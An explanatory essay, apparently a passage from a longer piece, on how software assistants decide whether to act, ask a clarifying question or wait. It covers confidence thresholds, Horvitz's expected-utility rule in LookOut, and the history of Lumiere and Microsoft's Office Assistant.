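| Owen Barnhill, "Hockey pool" | 0.9086 | Hockey |
| S. Fillmore, "Hockey pool" | 0.9090 | Hockey |

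The message about the Habs has the same sender as the new one, so nearly all of its distance of 0.8714 comes from the subject (0.88 × 0.98), and the rest comes from the date (0.01 × 0.90). Adding up 1/distance gives a score of 2.272 for David and 2.201 for Hockey. Kozierok and Maes's formula gives the agent's confidence in David as 1 − 0.8714/0.9086, or about 0.04. The agent therefore does nothing, and the user has to notice that the message is still unfiled.

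Some MIT agents could ask other users' agents for advice when they were unsure. According to MIT News, an agent could post questions for the others on a bulletin board and learn over time which of them were good sources. This might help a new agent with no record of its own, but another person's agent can't tell whether this user thinks of the message as one from David or one about hockey.

The example shows a weakness in using a single number for confidence. Low confidence may mean that the agent has never seen anything similar, but here it has learned two conflicting habits well. The user could resolve the conflict with one click, but the original design gives the agent no way to ask.

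Fleming and Cohen's agent first checks whether the best score beats the next one by a fixed margin (they suggest 10%). In the hockey case the lead is only about 3%, so the agent calculates a "clarification factor", which depends on how close the scores are, how important the candidate actions are and how often the agent has interrupted the user recently. If the factor exceeds a "bother" threshold chosen by the user, the agent asks a clarifying question. Otherwise it puts the question in a box in the corner of the screen. The box shows how many questions are waiting, and the user can open it at any time.

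The sample question lists both folders with their scores and a reason for each. The user has filed 95% of David's messages under David and 100% of hockey-pool messages under Hockey. The percentages favor Hockey but the scores narrowly favor David, so it makes sense for the agent to ask. If the user picks Hockey, the agent proposes two rules, one for hockey-pool messages from David and one for those from anybody. The user can accept or edit either rule, and the agent then doesn't have to ask again.

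The waiting box is the best part of this design because it lets the agent hold a question without interrupting the user. A question about filing an email can wait until the evening. The box would be less useful for an invitation that needs an answer within the hour, and the clarification factor, as Fleming and Cohen describe it, takes no account of deadlines. They reported no trial of the agent in this paper. In *A user modeling approach for reasoning about interaction sensitive to bother*, Cohen, Jung and colleagues (2011) later applied the idea of weighing up bother to decisions in hospitals.

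SwiftFile, a program Jameson describes, handled email more simply by offering buttons for filing a message in likely folders. The user could press one, or ignore them all and file the message as usual. With one button for David and another for Hockey, the tie would hardly matter. Because the buttons take up little room and require no response, the program can be wrong most of the time without causing much trouble.

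### Learning whether the user wants help

An agent's help can be unwelcome even when the agent is confident and correct. Suppose a user is scheduling a meeting for Saturday, and the agent has learned that one participant never attends on Saturdays. Some users would want the agent to propose another date, some would want only a warning, and others would prefer that it say nothing. The agent can't tell which response the user wants from its confidence in the proposed date.

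Schiaffino and Amandi (2004), in *User–Interface Agent Interaction*, surveyed 42 people, some who had built interface agents and others who had encountered only the assistants in Microsoft Office. Of these, 76% accepted interruptions only if the matter was important and relevant, 10% did not mind being interrupted, and 14% would not tolerate any interruption. Nobody wanted an agent that always acted on its own. The largest group, 45%, would let an agent act only if they were sure what it would do, and 36% only if they had asked it to.

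Nine in ten also said they would forgive mistakes from a new agent but not from one they had used for a long time. This complicates gradual delegation, in which the user lowers the do-it threshold as the agent proves reliable. The agent then does the most on its own when people are least willing to forgive its mistakes.

Schiaffino and Amandi's later *Polite Personal Agents* (2006) described an agent that learned these preferences from how people reacted to its help. It recorded each situation, whether it had given a warning, made a suggestion or acted, whether it had interrupted the user, and what the user did next. It then looked for rules that covered at least 10% of the records and held in at least 80% of the cases where they applied.

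Their example is a user called Smith, who responds to quiet notices about his office meetings by telling the agent to interrupt him next time. The resulting rule covers 60% of the records and has no exceptions. The agent's certainty about a preference is

certainty = 0.7 × coverage + 0.15 × agreement − 0.15 × disagreement

where agreement and disagreement are the shares of the related evidence for and against it. For Smith this gives 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 1 − 0.15 × 0 = 0.57. That is well above the cut-off of 0.2, so the agent interrupts him the next time. If it has no learned preference for a situation, it falls back on the confidence of its prediction.

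Schiaffino and Amandi compared this agent with one that used confidence thresholds alone. They interviewed 12 people about their preferences and built 39 data sets from the answers, each with 30 to 125 interactions. The data covered four calendar problems, such as overlapping events and work scheduled on a holiday. On average, the agent that learned preferences gave the right kind of help 70% of the time, compared with 60% for the threshold agent. The gap was clearest when a problem came up often and the user wanted only a warning, because the repeated interactions raised the threshold agent's confidence and it offered solutions instead.

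That is a real flaw in confidence thresholds, and more data would make it worse. The ten-point gap is weaker evidence, because Schiaffino and Amandi generated the interactions from stated preferences and then scored each agent against the same preferences, which favors a method designed to recover them. *Personalizing user–agent interaction* (Schiaffino and Amandi, 2006) reports a test of a related algorithm with 30 people using a calendar program. Half had an agent with the algorithm and half had one without it. The agent with the algorithm gave the right help more often, but the results appear only as a graph of averages.

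Hui and Boutilier (2006) sorted users into types by their attitudes toward being helped. In simulations, their system could infer a user's type quickly and adapt when attitudes changed. They fitted a more realistic model to the behavior of 45 people, but tested the resulting assistant on only four.

### A shared plan instead of a prediction

Maes and Kozierok acknowledged that their agent could learn only from repetitive behavior. Each business trip involves new cities and constraints, so past trips are a poor guide to what the traveler wants now. The travel assistant that Rich and Sidner built in *COLLAGEN* (1998) didn't need to predict this because it shared an explicit plan with the user. The state of the plan showed what could happen next and which of them could do it.

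Collagen, the software that keeps track of the plan, draws on research by Barbara Grosz and Sidner into how people collaborate. Partners need a common goal, an agreed way to reach it, and a shared understanding of who can and will do each step. Rich and Sidner use the word "recipe" for a list of steps that reach a goal, with some constraints on their order. When the user does something, Collagen checks whether it contributes to the current goal. An action contributes if it achieves the goal, is a step toward it, or settles which recipe to use, who will carry out a step, or a missing detail such as the route. Anything else counts as an interruption. Collagen then lists the actions that would move the plan forward, and the agent normally takes the most important one that isn't reserved for the user.

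In the demonstration, a sales representative in Boston has to visit Dallas, Denver and San Francisco and be home by five on Friday for a son's piano recital. The user clicks on the cities and presses "Ok", which lets the agent take the next step. The trip has no recipe yet, so the agent asks how to schedule it. The user chooses to work backward from the end of the trip, and the agent proposes starting with the flight from San Francisco to Boston. It leaves the times to the user, since only the user knows them.

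Later, the user restricts the search to American Airlines, which leaves no possible itineraries. The agent searches the flight database, finds that adding United would help, and proposes this. Once the user agrees, the agent clicks the United button itself, and four itineraries become available.

The user states the goal by choosing phrases from a menu, and the agent never calculates a confidence level. If the agent lacks something it needs, it asks, but the user can keep clicking in the travel program without answering.

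But somebody has to write the recipes by hand, which is the kind of work Maes and Kozierok had wanted to avoid. Rich and Sidner's travel library had eight recipes, which they thought was about half of what the subject needed. The plan also doesn't determine exactly when the agent should speak. Collagen had no general method for this, so Rich and Sidner improvised one for the travel agent, which waved a hand-shaped cursor when it had something important to contribute. Some people who saw it said it should simply interrupt. Rich and Sidner had watched seven people use the travel program without the agent, but had not yet compared how people did with and without it.

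### What a confidence threshold leaves out

Rich and Sidner's agent asks the user to agree before it changes anything in the travel program. This rule is safe but crude, because the agent would need the same agreement to select an airline, which the user can undo in a second, as to pay for a ticket.

Confidence also doesn't account for the stakes. The 0.92 for Ana's invitation measures how well the precedents agree, but not the consequences if they are misleading. The agent rates the importance of people and topics, but it uses these ratings to predict the user's response, and they don't make it more careful. It may even act sooner on an invitation from an important sender if the user reliably accepts that person's invitations.

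The stakes affect the agent's decision only through the user's settings. A user who would hate to decline a meeting by mistake can raise the do-it threshold for declining. But this setting covers every refusal, even though the stakes vary, and the same is true of acceptances. Accepting Ana's invitation is harmless in most weeks but embarrassing in the week of the school concert, and the agent is equally confident in both cases. It may act only on meetings some way off, which helps a little because the user has time to read its report and withdraw.

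In Schiaffino and Amandi's survey, 85% of respondents tolerated some kinds of error less than others. Many said they would get really angry if an agent took a wrong action or made a severe mistake, but could tolerate a suggestion when they had wanted a warning.

To find a time for a group meeting, each agent in Kozierok and Maes's system rated how much its user wanted each possible time, on a scale from 0 to 100. The organizer's agent multiplied each person's ratings by that person's importance to the others, added up the results for each time and picked the time with the highest total. In the simulation, this twice produced a time that the whole group could accept. The agents used no such ratings when deciding whether to act on an invitation, either for the harm of a wrong answer or for the harm of leaving the invitation unanswered.

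To choose a good do-it threshold, a user would have to consider how often the agent is right at that level of confidence, how much trouble it saves when right, and how much damage it does when wrong. Maes and Kozierok offered a graph to help with the first and left the other two to the user's judgment. Horvitz's rule instead derives the thresholds from utilities.

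## How does expected utility choose between acting, asking and waiting?

A program can choose between acting, asking and waiting by estimating the expected utility of each, meaning how good it is likely to be for the user, and picking the highest. Horvitz set out this rule in 1999 and used it in LookOut, which added automatic scheduling to Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and used it to decide whether to wait, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

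### How LookOut estimated what the user wanted

LookOut worked in two stages. The first used a text classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which gives each word or phrase a weight, chosen to leave the widest gap between the relevant messages and the rest. For a new message, it estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment.

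The sender and the number of recipients also served as evidence. In a patent on the same method, *Decision-theoretic approach to harnessing text classification for guiding automated action*, Horvitz (2003) explained that a message sent to one person is more likely to lead to an appointment than one sent to a large group. A message about a meeting also counts for more if it comes from the user's manager. Ana's message names a day and an hour and has a single recipient, so it should get a high probability, while "Good luck, Bob, on your new venture" should get a low one.

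The second stage ran only if the probability was high enough or the user asked for it. LookOut searched the message for a date and time and interpreted them relative to when the sender wrote it, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's message meant today. Another patent, Horvitz's *Waiting prior to engaging in action for enhancement of automated service*, gives an example in which the program reads "How about lunch on Thursday?" and enters "Lunch with Bob" as close to noon on Thursday as the calendar allows.

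Horvitz's rule needs actual probabilities, so the classifier's confidence scores must be well calibrated. He reported no error rates or calibration figures, and the training set gives some reason to doubt the scores. Half of its messages were relevant to the calendar, but the share in most people's email is probably much smaller. Even a classifier that was perfectly calibrated on an even mix would be overconfident if only one message in ten were relevant and nothing corrected for the difference. A message it rated at 71% would then have only about a 21% chance of being relevant.

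LookOut kept learning, so it could adapt to some extent. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as relevant, and it retrained the classifier on a schedule the user could set.

Users could also choose how much the program did unprompted. In manual mode it did nothing until they clicked its icon, though it could show a red check mark whenever it would otherwise have acted. In the basic automatic mode, it opened Outlook windows, filled them in and asked questions through ordinary dialog boxes. A third mode added an animated character that spoke the questions and listened for answers such as "sure" or "go away".

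### Four outcomes and one threshold

The simplest case is a program that can only act or wait. The user either has the goal of scheduling something (G) or does not (¬G), and the program either acts (A) or does not (¬A). Each of the four possible outcomes has its own utility. Horvitz explained the rule with symbols and graphs, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

| Outcome | Symbol | What happens with a message | Illustrative utility |
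|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted action | u(A,G) | A draft appointment appears and the user saves it | 1 |
| Unwanted action | u(A,¬G) | A calendar covers the message and the user has to close it | 0.2 |
| Missed need | u(¬A,G) | The user opens the calendar and types in the appointment | 0.3 |
| Correct silence | u(¬A,¬G) | The user reads on undisturbed | 0.9 |

Let p stand for p(G|E), the probability that the user has the goal given the evidence E, which here is mainly the message. The expected utilities are

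eu(act) = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

eu(wait) = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

With the illustrative numbers, acting is worth 0.2 + 0.8p and waiting is worth 0.9 − 0.6p. Plotted against p, the line for acting rises and the line for waiting falls. They cross at the threshold p*, above which the program should act.

To find p* in general, let B be the benefit of acting when the user wants it, u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), and let H be the harm of acting when the user doesn't, u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G). Acting and waiting are equally good when the expected benefit equals the expected harm:

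p* × B = (1 − p*) × H

p* = H / (H + B)

In the example, B is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and H is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so p* is 0.5. If the harm were three times the benefit, p* would be 0.75. Because p* depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit, a designer just needs to judge how bad an unwanted calendar window is compared with having to type in an appointment by hand.

### Adding a question

Asking adds two more outcomes. The program may ask a user who has the goal, with utility u(D,G), or one who does not, with utility u(D,¬G), where D stands for dialog. Horvitz observed that asking about an unwanted service is usually better than providing it, while asking about a wanted one is usually worse than just getting on with it. Utilities of 0.8 with the goal and 0.7 without it fit that description. The expected utility of asking is then

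eu(ask) = p × 0.8 + (1 − p) × 0.7 = 0.7 + 0.1p

This third line is nearly flat, because asking has fairly high utility either way. It crosses the waiting line where 0.9 − 0.6p = 0.7 + 0.1p, at p = 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. It crosses the acting line where 0.7 + 0.1p = 0.2 + 0.8p, at p = 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The program should therefore wait below 0.29, ask between 0.29 and 0.71, and act above 0.71.

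| Probability of the goal | Act | Ask | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.84 | Wait |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.54 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.36 | Act |

The original threshold of 0.5 no longer matters, because at that point asking is worth 0.75, while acting and waiting are worth 0.6 each. In symbols, the two new thresholds are

wait or ask: [u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] / [u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G) + u(D,G) − u(¬A,G)]

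ask or act: [u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / [u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G) + u(A,G) − u(D,G)]

Users could change LookOut's default utilities, or skip the utilities and set the two thresholds directly, much as Maes's users did. In his patent, Horvitz gave thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7 as an example, and suggested that a wary user might require 90% before the program acted alone and a more trusting one 70%.

Doctors already had a similar scheme. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* traces it to a 1980 model by Pauker and a colleague, in which a doctor does nothing if a disease is unlikely enough, treats it if it is likely enough, and orders a test in between. The paper notes that tests can be expensive and sometimes harmful. Interrupting somebody with a question has similar drawbacks on a smaller scale.

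### What a question is worth

The utilities of 0.8 and 0.7 for asking follow from the assumption that the user always answers correctly. If the answer is yes, the program acts, which is worth 1, and if the answer is no, it stays quiet, which is worth 0.9. Subtracting 0.2 for the bother of being asked gives 0.8 and 0.7.

Suppose a question reduces utility by c rather than 0.2. Asking is then the best choice only when the answer adds more than c to expected utility. Below p = 0.5, the best alternative is to wait, and a perfect answer improves on waiting by 0.7p because the program can help the users who want it. Above 0.5, the best alternative is to act, and a perfect answer improves on acting by 0.7(1 − p) because the program can leave alone the users who don't want help. The gain is greatest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.35, so if c is greater than 0.35, asking is never the best choice, whatever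 the value of p.

The same assumption simplifies the thresholds to c/B for asking and 1 − c/H for acting. A user who sets the threshold for acting at 90% is therefore treating an unwanted action as ten times as bad as a question, compared with about three times as bad at 70%. Horvitz pointed out that any directly chosen threshold implies a set of utilities, and this calculation is a quick way to check whether those utilities are reasonable.

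Answers can be wrong, because users misread questions and a speech recognizer may mishear "no". *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* allows for this in the medical version of the rule by weighting each outcome by the chance that a test gives the right result. If one answer in ten is wrong, the value of asking in the calendar example falls to 0.73 when the user has the goal and 0.63 when the user doesn't. The program should then ask only when the probability of the goal is between about 0.39 and 0.61.

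The calculation also works for questions with more than two answers. Dong, Hu and colleagues applied it to language-model agents in *Value of Information* (2026). For each possible question, the agent estimates how likely each answer is, what it would do after hearing it, and how good that would be. The value of the question is the average result after an answer minus the result of the best action available now. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the utility lost by asking. At p = 0.6 in the calendar example, acting now is worth 0.68 and acting on a perfect answer is worth 0.96. The answer is therefore worth 0.28, or 0.08 after subtracting the 0.20 lost by asking.

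Dong and colleagues compared this method with asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The tasks included guessing an animal, where a correct answer earned 1 point, and diagnosing a disease, where it earned 10. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty per question. This supports Horvitz's objection to a fixed confidence threshold, since the right threshold changed with the stakes and the penalty for asking.

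A question can also remove a lot of uncertainty and still be worthless. The program might be unsure whether Ana wants to discuss this year's budget or next year's, but the appointment goes in the same place either way. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested this distinction with ambiguous factual questions. Methods that asked to reduce uncertainty were almost as accurate as one that asked only when the reply was likely to improve the result, but with one of the models tested, they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

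On household tasks, such as making an omelet for somebody with unstated preferences, the value-based method satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. All the users were simulated, so the results show that the calculation works when its assumptions roughly hold, but not how real people feel about the questions.

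Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let the simulated users correct an answer after receiving it. The value-based method then asked fewer questions, because a correction to a wrong answer provided the same information as a reply to a question. Similarly, if LookOut drafts an appointment for the wrong Thursday, the user can drag it to the right one, which provides the information the program would otherwise have asked for.

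People seem to weigh questions in a broadly similar way. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, asked 125 people how they would answer a customer who wants to know what drinks a bar has. When the list was long, people were more likely to ask what the customer wanted if they had no idea than if they could guess. When the list was short, being able to guess made no clear difference to whether they asked, and uncertain participants more often just listed everything.

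In a second experiment, 120 people rated imagined situations in which the task was to follow a request, such as fetching a pot from a cabinet. Adding a second cabinet raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, but a third added nothing. Making mistakes more serious, for example by changing the task from opening a cabinet to breaking down a door with a sledgehammer, added only about 4 points. People therefore responded to both uncertainty and stakes, as the rule requires, but the response to stakes was surprisingly small. They might be more careful in real situations.

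User satisfaction is a poor measure of a clarifying question's value. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that clarifying questions can make people feel better understood and more willing to accept an answer that still contains problems. A designer who based u(D,G) on satisfaction ratings would probably set it too high.

### Actions that cannot be undone

The numbers so far suit a calendar window, which the user can close in a second. If the program instead permanently deleted files it expected the user no longer wanted, an unwanted action might have a utility of −9, with everything else unchanged. Acting would then have an expected utility of −9 + 10p, which exceeds the 0.7 + 0.1p for asking only when p is above 9.7/9.9, or about 0.98.

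A program that is 95% sure should therefore ask, although in the calendar case it would act at 71%. The threshold for asking stays at 29%, since neither a correctly answered question nor waiting puts the files at risk. A program with a single confidence threshold would treat the two cases alike.

A utility of −9 is outside the scale of 0 to 1 that Horvitz used, but adding 9 to every utility and dividing by 10 puts them all on that scale without changing the thresholds. An unwanted deletion then has a utility of 0 and the other outcomes fall between 0.93 and 1, because the bother of answering a question is minor compared with losing files.

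Wrong answers matter much more here too. If one answer in ten is wrong, a program that asks about a deletion will sometimes get a "yes" from somebody who meant "no". Asking is then better than waiting only if the probability that the user wants the deletion is above about 0.73. Below that, the program does better to leave the files alone without asking.

The rule still permits the program to delete files without asking when it is 99% sure, and it will be wrong one time in a hundred. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which extends the comparison of acting, asking and waiting to language-model agents, objects to letting a large enough benefit outweigh a lack of permission. Under its scheme, an agent that doesn't know whether it is authorized to change something outside the conversation may ask, but may not make the change. That seems the better policy for permanent deletions, because a positive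 expected utility does little for a user who loses files without having agreed to the deletion.

### Attention, haste and screen space

The utilities can change from one minute to the next, and the thresholds change with them. Horvitz gave three examples. An unwanted action is worse for a user who is absorbed in another task. A missed need is worse for a user in a hurry, who has less time to do the job by hand. An unwanted action is less annoying on a large screen, because a new window is less likely to cover what the user is reading.

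Horvitz described these shifts for a program that can only act or wait. The table adds the two thresholds for a program that can also ask, again using illustrative numbers.

| Situation | Changed utility | Act instead of wait, if it can't ask | Start asking | Start acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| User absorbed in another task | Unwanted action falls from 0.2 to 0 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
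| User in a hurry | Missed need falls from 0.3 to 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Larger screen | Unwanted action rises from 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Permanent deletion | Unwanted action falls from 0.2 to −9 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.98 |

Once the program can ask, haste lowers the threshold for asking instead of the one for acting. The threshold for acting stays the same because a program choosing between asking and acting will help either way.

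Concentration is harder to handle because a question also disturbs somebody who is absorbed in their work, so the penalty for asking should rise too. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while the value of an unwanted action falls to 0, the program starts asking at a probability of 0.43 and starts acting at 0.67, which is lower than before. The busy user therefore gets fewer questions and more unrequested actions. Most busy people probably do not want this, and a designer would need to check for it. The threshold for acting rises only if concentration increases the harm of an unwanted action by a larger proportion than it increases the penalty for asking.

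The program also has to find out whether the user is busy. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003) described a later system, the Notification Platform, that estimated this from the user's calendar, computer activity, sounds in the room and the direction of the user's head. For each message, the system calculated how much more valuable it would be now than when the user would otherwise see it, then subtracted the cost of the disruption to get a net value in dollars. At one moment in the paper's example, only two instant messages were worth delivering. Users could adjust the costs of interruption with sliders, which were simpler than assigning utilities but still relied on people knowing how much an interruption bothered them.

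### Waiting for the right moment

Even an offer the user wants can come too early or too late. If LookOut opened the calendar as soon as Ana's message appeared, the calendar would cover the message before the user had read it. If LookOut waited too long, the user would already have opened the calendar by hand.

Horvitz therefore measured how long several users took to call up the scheduling service themselves after opening a message. The delay grew slowly with length for short messages, faster for medium ones, and then leveled off for long ones, forming an S-shaped curve known as a sigmoid. In the data shown for one user, the delay stayed within about ten seconds for messages of up to 2,500 bytes, or roughly 400 words.

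A standard formula for such a curve is

delay = shortest + (longest − shortest) / (1 + e^(−k(L − m)))

where L is the length of the message, m is the length at the middle of the curve, and k sets how steep it is. For example, if the shortest delay is 2 seconds and the longest 8, with m at 1,000 bytes and k at 0.004, the program waits 2.2 seconds after the user opens a message of 200 bytes, 5 seconds for one of 1,000 and 7.9 seconds for one of 2,000.

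LookOut used a default curve based on the studies, but it could also learn a user's own timing or wait a fixed time that the user chose. In his patent on waiting, Horvitz suggested measuring only the new part of a message, not the earlier emails quoted below it. He also proposed recording how many dates the message contained and where the first one appeared. A related patent, *Learning by observing a user's activity*, explains that the purpose is to avoid interrupting users until they have probably finished reading.

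This is a sensible way to get timing data without questioning users. But it measures only when people who wanted the calendar were ready to open it, and leaves out people who didn't want it. It also doesn't show how either group would have reacted to an offer at that moment, which the utility of asking depends on.

The delay is separate from the choice between acting, asking and waiting, although Horvitz noted that a designer could combine them by making the utilities depend on time. When LookOut offered help, its animated character also stayed on the screen longer if the user was more likely to want it, and longer still if the system detected a "hmmm". If the user didn't answer, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

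### Doing less, but correctly

Even when the user clearly wants an appointment, it may be unclear which one. If Ana writes "let's meet sometime next week", the program has no hour to fill in, and any guess will probably be wrong. In such cases LookOut opened the calendar at the relevant day, week or month and left the user to choose the time. Horvitz described this as a preference for "doing less" but doing it correctly.

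Comparing expected utilities can justify showing the user a week of the calendar instead of drafting an appointment. Suppose a correct draft is worth 1, a wrong draft that the user has to notice and fix is worth 0.4, and a view of the right week is worth 0.8. If q is the probability that the program has found the right time, the draft's expected value is 0.4 + 0.6q, which exceeds the value of the week view only when q is above about 0.67. If q is 0.6, the draft is worth only 0.76, so the program should show the week.

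Instead of asking which day Ana meant, the program can open the calendar at the right week. This doesn't require an answer from the user, and it leaves them little to do to schedule the appointment. It works only for tasks that can be partly done, so it wouldn't work for sending Ana an acceptance.

### The twelve principles

The rule is one part of Horvitz's list of twelve principles for mixed-initiative interfaces. The first principle is that such an interface should be built only if its automation offers real value over what users could do for themselves through direct manipulation. He also warned against using complex reasoning to patch a badly designed interface, a point Shneiderman would have welcomed.

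Four of the principles concern whether a system should step in. It should consider its uncertainty about the user's goals, weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting, use dialog to resolve important uncertainties, and time its help to suit the user's attention.

Another four principles reduce the harm from wrong decisions. Users should be able to start or stop the service easily and reject an offer with a natural gesture or by ignoring it. The system should do less when it is less sure, and users should be able to complete or refine whatever it produces. The last three are about behavior over a longer period. The system should be polite, remember recent exchanges so that users can refer back to them, and keep learning from what users do.

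The principles about mistakes also affect the thresholds, because they change the utilities. LookOut's icon was always on the screen, so a user could click it to get help the program had failed to offer. Suppose this raises the utility of a missed need from 0.3 to 0.7. The program should then ask only once the probability that the user wants help reaches about 0.67, instead of 0.29. It should still act at 0.71, which leaves only a narrow range in which it should ask. Making an unwanted window easy to dismiss lowers the threshold for acting, because unwanted actions do less harm.

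How much a program should do unprompted therefore depends partly on its controls. Good controls can justify more initiative by making unwanted actions easy to undo, or less by making the job easy for users to do themselves. This connects the two sides of the 1997 debate more strongly than the idea that agents and direct manipulation can simply coexist.

### What Horvitz tested

LookOut was a prototype, which Microsoft later described as an early exploration. Horvitz demonstrated it in a national television commercial. The 1999 paper reports the timing study but no controlled comparison of scheduling with and without LookOut.

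Horvitz argued that LookOut saved effort because it reduced the number of steps. Without it, users had to open the calendar, find the day, enter the times and type in a subject. With it, they could get a draft automatically or with one interaction, and even a wrong guess usually left them near the right place in the calendar. This argument is plausible for messages that call for an appointment. But the step count leaves out the time users spent closing windows they didn't want and checking drafts that looked right, so it can't show whether LookOut saved time overall.

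## Why was the Office Assistant disliked, and was unrequested help to blame?

The Office Assistant was a cartoon character that Microsoft added to Word, Excel and its other Office programs in January 1997. It answered questions about the software and offered tips and help that users had not asked for. The default character was a paperclip, officially named Clippit but soon known as Clippy. Many users detested it, and Microsoft (2001) turned it off by default in Office XP. The company said Office had become so easy to use that people no longer needed the Assistant.

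Unrequested help was part of the reason people disliked the Office Assistant, known as Clippy, but it probably wasn't enough on its own. In an experiment at Georgia Tech, students who disliked Clippy mostly welcomed unrequested tips from a more competent assistant. Clippy offered help that many users did not need, offered it again after they had refused, and put it in a window they had to deal with. The experiments don't show how much each of these faults contributed to the dislike.

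### Lumiere

Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research began the Lumiere project in 1993 to build software that could work out what a user needed help with and whether the user would welcome it. To see how hard this was, they first had people try it. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes these Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person plays the part of the computer system. Users worked on tasks in Excel, believing that an experimental help system was watching them and would occasionally guess what they needed. In another room, Excel experts who didn't know the tasks watched a copy of the user's screen and typed advice, which appeared on a second monitor.

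The experts could work out what users were trying to do, but they were usually unsure. Their bad advice did harm because users took it seriously, even though they thought the system was experimental. When users began trying out the features mentioned in the advice, the experts concluded that they had guessed correctly and gave more of the same advice. With practice, the experts became more cautious, started sentences with "if you are trying to", and broke their advice into small steps.

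Any assistant that learns from whether users follow its advice could develop the same problem. The studies also show that an unwanted offer can set a user back by much more than the second it takes to close a window.

Horvitz and colleagues noted clues that seemed to indicate a need for help, including searching through menus, pausing suddenly, undoing a recent action, and doing something the long way when a shortcut existed. They put these clues into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link variables that influence each other, with probabilities attached. In one small network, the user's expertise and the difficulty of the task affect whether the user would welcome help. A user who would welcome help is more likely to pause and to search through menus. But users also pause when something unrelated distracts them, so a pause alone is weak evidence.

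As an invented example of how the clues combine, suppose that a user would welcome help at 100 out of 1,000 moments. The user has just paused at 60 of those 100 moments and at 180 of the other 900, so the probability that a user who has paused would welcome help is 60/240, or 25%. If the user has also searched through several menus at 30 of those 60 moments and 18 of those 180, the two clues together raise the probability to 30/48, or about 63%. Lumiere also gave clues less weight as they aged. For some clues, experts specified how many further actions would halve their influence.

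The Excel prototype used such evidence to estimate which of about 40 problems the user was likely to have. If the user typed a question, the prototype combined this estimate with another based on the words in the question. It separately estimated the probability that the user would welcome help at that moment. A user who is obviously making a chart may still not want help with it.

Lumiere offered help only when this second probability passed a threshold the user had set. In one demonstration, a user searched through several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused, and a small window of suggestions appeared. The window did not take the focus, so the user could keep typing in the spreadsheet. If the user ignored the window, it displayed "Sorry for the Bother..." and closed, and Lumiere did not offer help again until the most likely topics had changed.

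The window also had a slider, which Horvitz calls a "volume control" in *Lumiere Project*, that users could move toward "bother me less" or "bother me more" to change the threshold. This seems easier than choosing a number in advance, because users can adjust it while the interruption is on screen. Lumiere could also record the problems a user seemed to have during a session and recommend things to read at the end. Horvitz wrote that the designs showed promise for reducing disruption, but neither account gives measurements of how users reacted to them.

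### What went into Office 97

Office 97 used a reduced version of Lumiere's method for working out what users needed, but left out its method for deciding when to interrupt. According to Horvitz and colleagues, the Assistant covered far more possible goals than the Lumiere prototype, up to thousands in each program. But it considered only a few simple, recent actions, ignored even those when the user typed a question, and kept no record of the user's skills. It also used its estimates only when the user asked for help. Microsoft's *More about learning from the past* gives the example of a user who chooses Print, cancels, and chooses Print again. If the user then clicked on the character, the Assistant was supposed to suggest help with printing.

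A separate, fairly simple set of rules made the character appear with tips. Horvitz writes that when the researchers heard of this plan, they worried it would distract users. *Making Agents Less Annoying* (2004), a Lund University paper, notes the irony that the Assistant came from a project with a volume control.

Steven Sinofsky, who led the Office 97 design team, writes in his memoir, *Hardcore Software*, that his team wanted the Assistant to act like the office "guru", the colleague everyone went to for help with Word or Excel. He recalls that the hardest part was deciding when the Assistant should appear, and that the AI "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands. But "the mistake", as he calls it, was a rule that needed no AI. When a user started a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed Return, the Assistant offered to help with the letter. Users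 who accepted got a complicated series of screens with many options, most of which went unused.

Both men had reputations to protect. Horvitz was defending his research, and his account mentions Office 2003, so he wrote or updated it after the Assistant had become a joke. Sinofsky was defending his team, and was hurt when Horvitz told *The Economist* that the product had used too little of the researchers' technology. The 1998 paper is better evidence than either account, because in it the researchers listed what Office had left out without blaming anybody, while they were still working with the Office division. The paper and Sinofsky's story about the letter both support Horvitz's account of what shipped.

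Lumiere's method might not have worked in Office. The prototype handled about 40 problems in one program, and Sinofsky may be right that the full product was too big for the method.

Their comments at the time were more cheerful. In Salon's *Tough Room for the 'Toons*, published in May 1997, Horvitz called the Assistant "very much a first pass". Sinofsky said feedback had been overwhelmingly positive and dismissed the complaints on internet newsgroups as unrepresentative. He was promoting a new product, but people who post complaints are indeed not a random sample of users. The dislike was clearly common, but none of these accounts includes a figure for how common it was, particularly among the beginners Microsoft most wanted to help.

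### An experiment with a more competent assistant

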